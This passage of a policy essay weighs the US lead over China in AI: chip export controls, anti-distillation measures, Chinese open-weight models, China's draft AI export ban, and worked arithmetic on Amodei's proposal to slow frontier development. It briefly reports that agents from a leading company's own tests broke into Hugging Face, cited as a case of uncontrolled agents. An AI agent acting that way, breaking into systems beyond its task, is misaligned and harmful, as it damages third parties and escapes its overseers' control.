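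But the nine-month figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured a lag of that size since the new rule. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 compares models released before the rule. Rankings can also mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, down from 55 earlier in the autumn, but the company that runs the index changed its method between the two scores, so the drop probably doesn't reflect a change in the model. And if Zhipu delays a finished model, its lag measured by release date grows even though its engineers are no further behind.

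NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China kept narrowing the gap while controls were in force. That is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems, because the gap might have closed faster without them and the controls leaked. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of training data to use about 300 rented servers there.

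Jensen Huang, until recently the head of Nvidia, made the main case against export controls. He argued that they push China to build its own chips, while selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia would have profited from those sales, but DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and the American lead will be at risk if Chinese production grows as fast as in Rhodium's optimistic case. Huawei's chips are not yet a close substitute, since Tom's Hardware's figures indicate that Nvidia's Rubin chip can run models about 25 times as fast as Huawei's next accelerator.

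China could also retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American missiles and drones need, and NDTV notes that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. A planner therefore has to weigh a few extra months of lead in AI against possible shortages of these materials and components.

None of this helps against models that are already public. Controls imposed in November can't take GLM-5.3 away from anyone who downloaded it in August, and can only delay its successors.

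### Measures against distillation

In July, Anthropic urged tighter export controls and blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were catching up (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). According to NDTV, the US administration had not sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation by mid-September, though lawmakers were considering penalties. Most of the defence against distillation has come from American developers.

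Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of a single campaign of 151 million exchanges. Cuts of that size would reduce such a campaign to between about 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges. The higher figure is nearly as many as the 16 million exchanges in all the Chinese campaigns Anthropic had disclosed in February.

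These defences may protect coding skill least. A customer who runs a coding agent has to see the commands it issues, because many run on the customer's own machine. A Chinese developer can record those commands, run tests to check whether the code works, and train on the successes. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure came from a MiniMax campaign that focused on coding agents. Distillers can also hide their identity by going through resellers. So the overall lag could grow while the lag in software engineering barely changes.

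Even partly blocking distillation could help. On IFP's figures, the lag would reach nine months if distillation's contribution fell from 6.5 months to four, a cut of less than 40%. But removing 90% of the data wouldn't remove 90% of the benefit, since a distiller would presumably keep the most useful exchanges. The strongest objection is that blocking distillation completely might require American companies to refuse many legitimate foreign customers, which would cost them revenue and make allies more likely to use Chinese models.

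### Chinese open-weight models at home

The US government could also limit Americans' use of Chinese open-weight models. The argument is strongest for government use, where a hidden weakness or foreign influence in a model could do the most harm. Agencies can stop using a model and can afford American substitutes.

A wider ban would do little against attackers, because people who already break into banks would ignore a rule about downloads. Those who obeyed it would include small companies that use cheap models to search their own code for flaws. The ban would also cost Chinese developers little, because free downloads bring in little money. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

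The alternative is to compete. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models. A lead in closed models does not help a user who needs to run a model on their own machines. According to Tom's Hardware, American developers are catching up in small models. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a comparable Qwen model from Alibaba. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro still ranks first among large open-weight models.

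An American company that published a strong model would also help attackers, but only to the extent that the model was better than what they could already download. Publishing a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add little danger, while publishing one as good as Mythos 5 would give every criminal and every Chinese laboratory that ability at once. The best Chinese open-weight model therefore sets a rough limit on how capable an American one can be without reducing the time defenders have to prepare, and that limit rises as Chinese companies release better models.

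### China's draft export ban

China has begun to treat its own models as worth protecting. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI (The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*, 2026). Ding and Anderson report that the draft would ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets.

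The general rules for powerful models are less strict and require a licence. By the reading in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), they would cover the core technology of any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. No released Chinese model is known to have reached this, and the largest used about a fifth as much.
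- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations of performance, usage, safety or similar measures.

The last condition depends directly on the lead, because a model needs a licence once it ranks high enough against foreign rivals. It is also the vaguest condition. Ranking organisations often disagree, and a model could need a licence because of one narrow ranking, even if it is weak at everything else.

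A commerce ministry spokesperson justified the controls by citing the risk that non-state actors would use AI against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). China probably also wants protection against foreign competitors. *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, presents the draft as a way to safeguard national security and protect core technologies. Charles Li of the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that, as China's models approach American ones, Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

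Strict enforcement of the export rule would make it harder for foreign criminals to get the best Chinese hacking models, so the gap between closed and open-weight models would grow. America's lead over China would stay the same, because the rule wouldn't stop Chinese developers from building such models or the Chinese state from using them at home. American and allied testers might find it harder to obtain those models and measure the lead.

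The ban's main weakness is that the ability to find flaws is dual-use. Depending on how broadly officials read "capable of attacking", the ban could cover any strong coding model or might cover only purpose-built tools such as ARTEX. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, and open-source exports could get automatic licences. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect, which would leave defenders less time to prepare while Beijing claims to be reducing the danger.

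### How far can the leader slow down?

Slowing development is the decision that depends most directly on how many months long the lead is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face had shown what an uncontrolled group of agents might do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

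Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, above all China, because otherwise the Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants that lead to be as large as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) adds proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

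Suppose American companies work at half speed for eight months while Chinese companies keep their pace. The American companies make four months of normal progress and the Chinese companies make eight, so the lead shrinks by four months. The eight-month overall lead that CAISI measured in spring 2026 would fall to four months. The six-month overall lead it measured in July would fall to two, and the four-month cyber lead would disappear.

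The lead shrinks less if the rival learns from the leader's models, because the leader's slowdown then slows the rival too. If a share *f* of the rival's speed depends on the leader's progress, the rival moves at 1 − *f*/2 of its normal pace when the leader works at half speed. Over the eight months, the lead then shrinks by 4 × (1 − *f*) months.

| Share of the rival's speed that depends on the leader | Lead lost | What remains of 8 months | Of 6 months | Of 4 months |
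|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A quarter | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Half | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 0 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

IFP's estimate gives some support to a share of half. If distillation always closes half the gap between the leader and where China would be on its own, China's pace is the average of the leader's pace and China's independent pace. With the leader at half speed, that average is 75% of normal, as in the third row. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains even more from following, since it can also copy proven techniques and buy last year's training data cheaply. It concludes that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

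That reassurance may not hold in cyber. GLM-5.3 made its large gain in building exploits while the best American cyber models were closed to the public, which suggests that Z.ai did not need to learn from them. If the share in cyber is close to zero, half speed for eight months would remove the whole lead. The effect would also take time to appear in any field, because a follower could keep learning from models the leader had already released.

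ChinaTalk considers a different policy, in which American companies keep building at full speed but test each model for six months longer before releasing it. Chinese companies would then have to wait six months longer to train on each new model's outputs. The real lead might hold or even grow, although the lead measured by release dates could shrink at first. The policy has another advantage for cybersecurity, because companies could let selected defenders use the model during the extra months.

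An evaluator could easily miss the damage from a slowdown. In the eight-month example with no learning, the Chinese companies end the slowdown at the level the American companies had reached when it began. The lag would still be eight calendar months, even though the Americans would be only four months of normal progress ahead. A government that relied on the published lag would believe that the slowdown had not reduced the American lead.

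Qian, a research scholar at the policy institute GovAI, raises a more basic problem with Amodei's limit. On a visit to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down comfortably. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody gave a clear answer. She infers from their policies that the real answer is "the larger, the better", and fears that the demand for a bigger lead will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

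If the rival keeps its pace and the leader wants to keep a reserve of *m* months, a lead of *L* months lets the leader go at half speed for 2 × (*L* − *m*) months. With an eight-month lead, a government that wants a two-month reserve could go at half speed for a year. One that wants six months, perhaps because its slowest organisations need that long to patch their systems, could do so for only four months. In cyber, where the lead is four months, the second government couldn't slow down at all. The result depends as much on *m* as on *L*, and no government has published a value for *m*.

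Some critics, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think any slowdown is too risky, and Trump has rejected the idea. Amodei himself said in an earlier ChinaTalk interview that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down alone. But he was already looking for a way to limit the risks of AI without letting China get ahead.

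Others doubt that the American and Chinese parts of Amodei's plan fit together. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, the outcome depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one of its four cases, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the newspaper, the follower stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as more harmful than it did before, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have that effect. Amodei's first essay gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

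This is a fair criticism of the essay's balance, but the model concerns what the follower wants to do. Chip controls are meant to limit what it can do, and they could still keep a sprint from succeeding. A mutual slowdown would also need verification. Countries could use satellites to count missiles for Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

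### What is a lead worth?

People who want the largest possible lead usually think that whoever is ahead will hold lasting power. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump said in September, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Amodei shares this view but would use part of the lead for safety.

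In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. The public record contains no example of such domination in hacking. The best American models have led in cyber throughout the testing period, yet Chinese groups still used cheap open-weight models to break into ministries and telecoms companies.

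There is stronger evidence for treating the lead as temporary. In about four months, GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. McGuire expects other countries to reach the level of the restricted American models "very soon" and wants a strategy to make infrastructure safe worldwide before they do. AISI's interest in the preparation window and OpenAI's subsidies for defenders follow the same reasoning. On this view, a seventh month of lead is worth pursuing only if somebody uses it to repair systems. But repairs have been slow even with the lead defenders already had.

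A third group thinks that pursuing a lead is itself dangerous. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run Global Times has already called the pacing plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American hegemony. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic's effort to be first induces others to race. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a government that is authoritarian at home does not necessarily threaten other countries.

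That last point is weak for cyberattacks, since Chinese state groups have repeatedly attacked foreign governments. The fear that a growing American lead could provoke China into a conflict is more plausible, but no known attack has yet been a response to a gap in AI capability. There is better evidence for the risk of accidents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a leading company's own tests.
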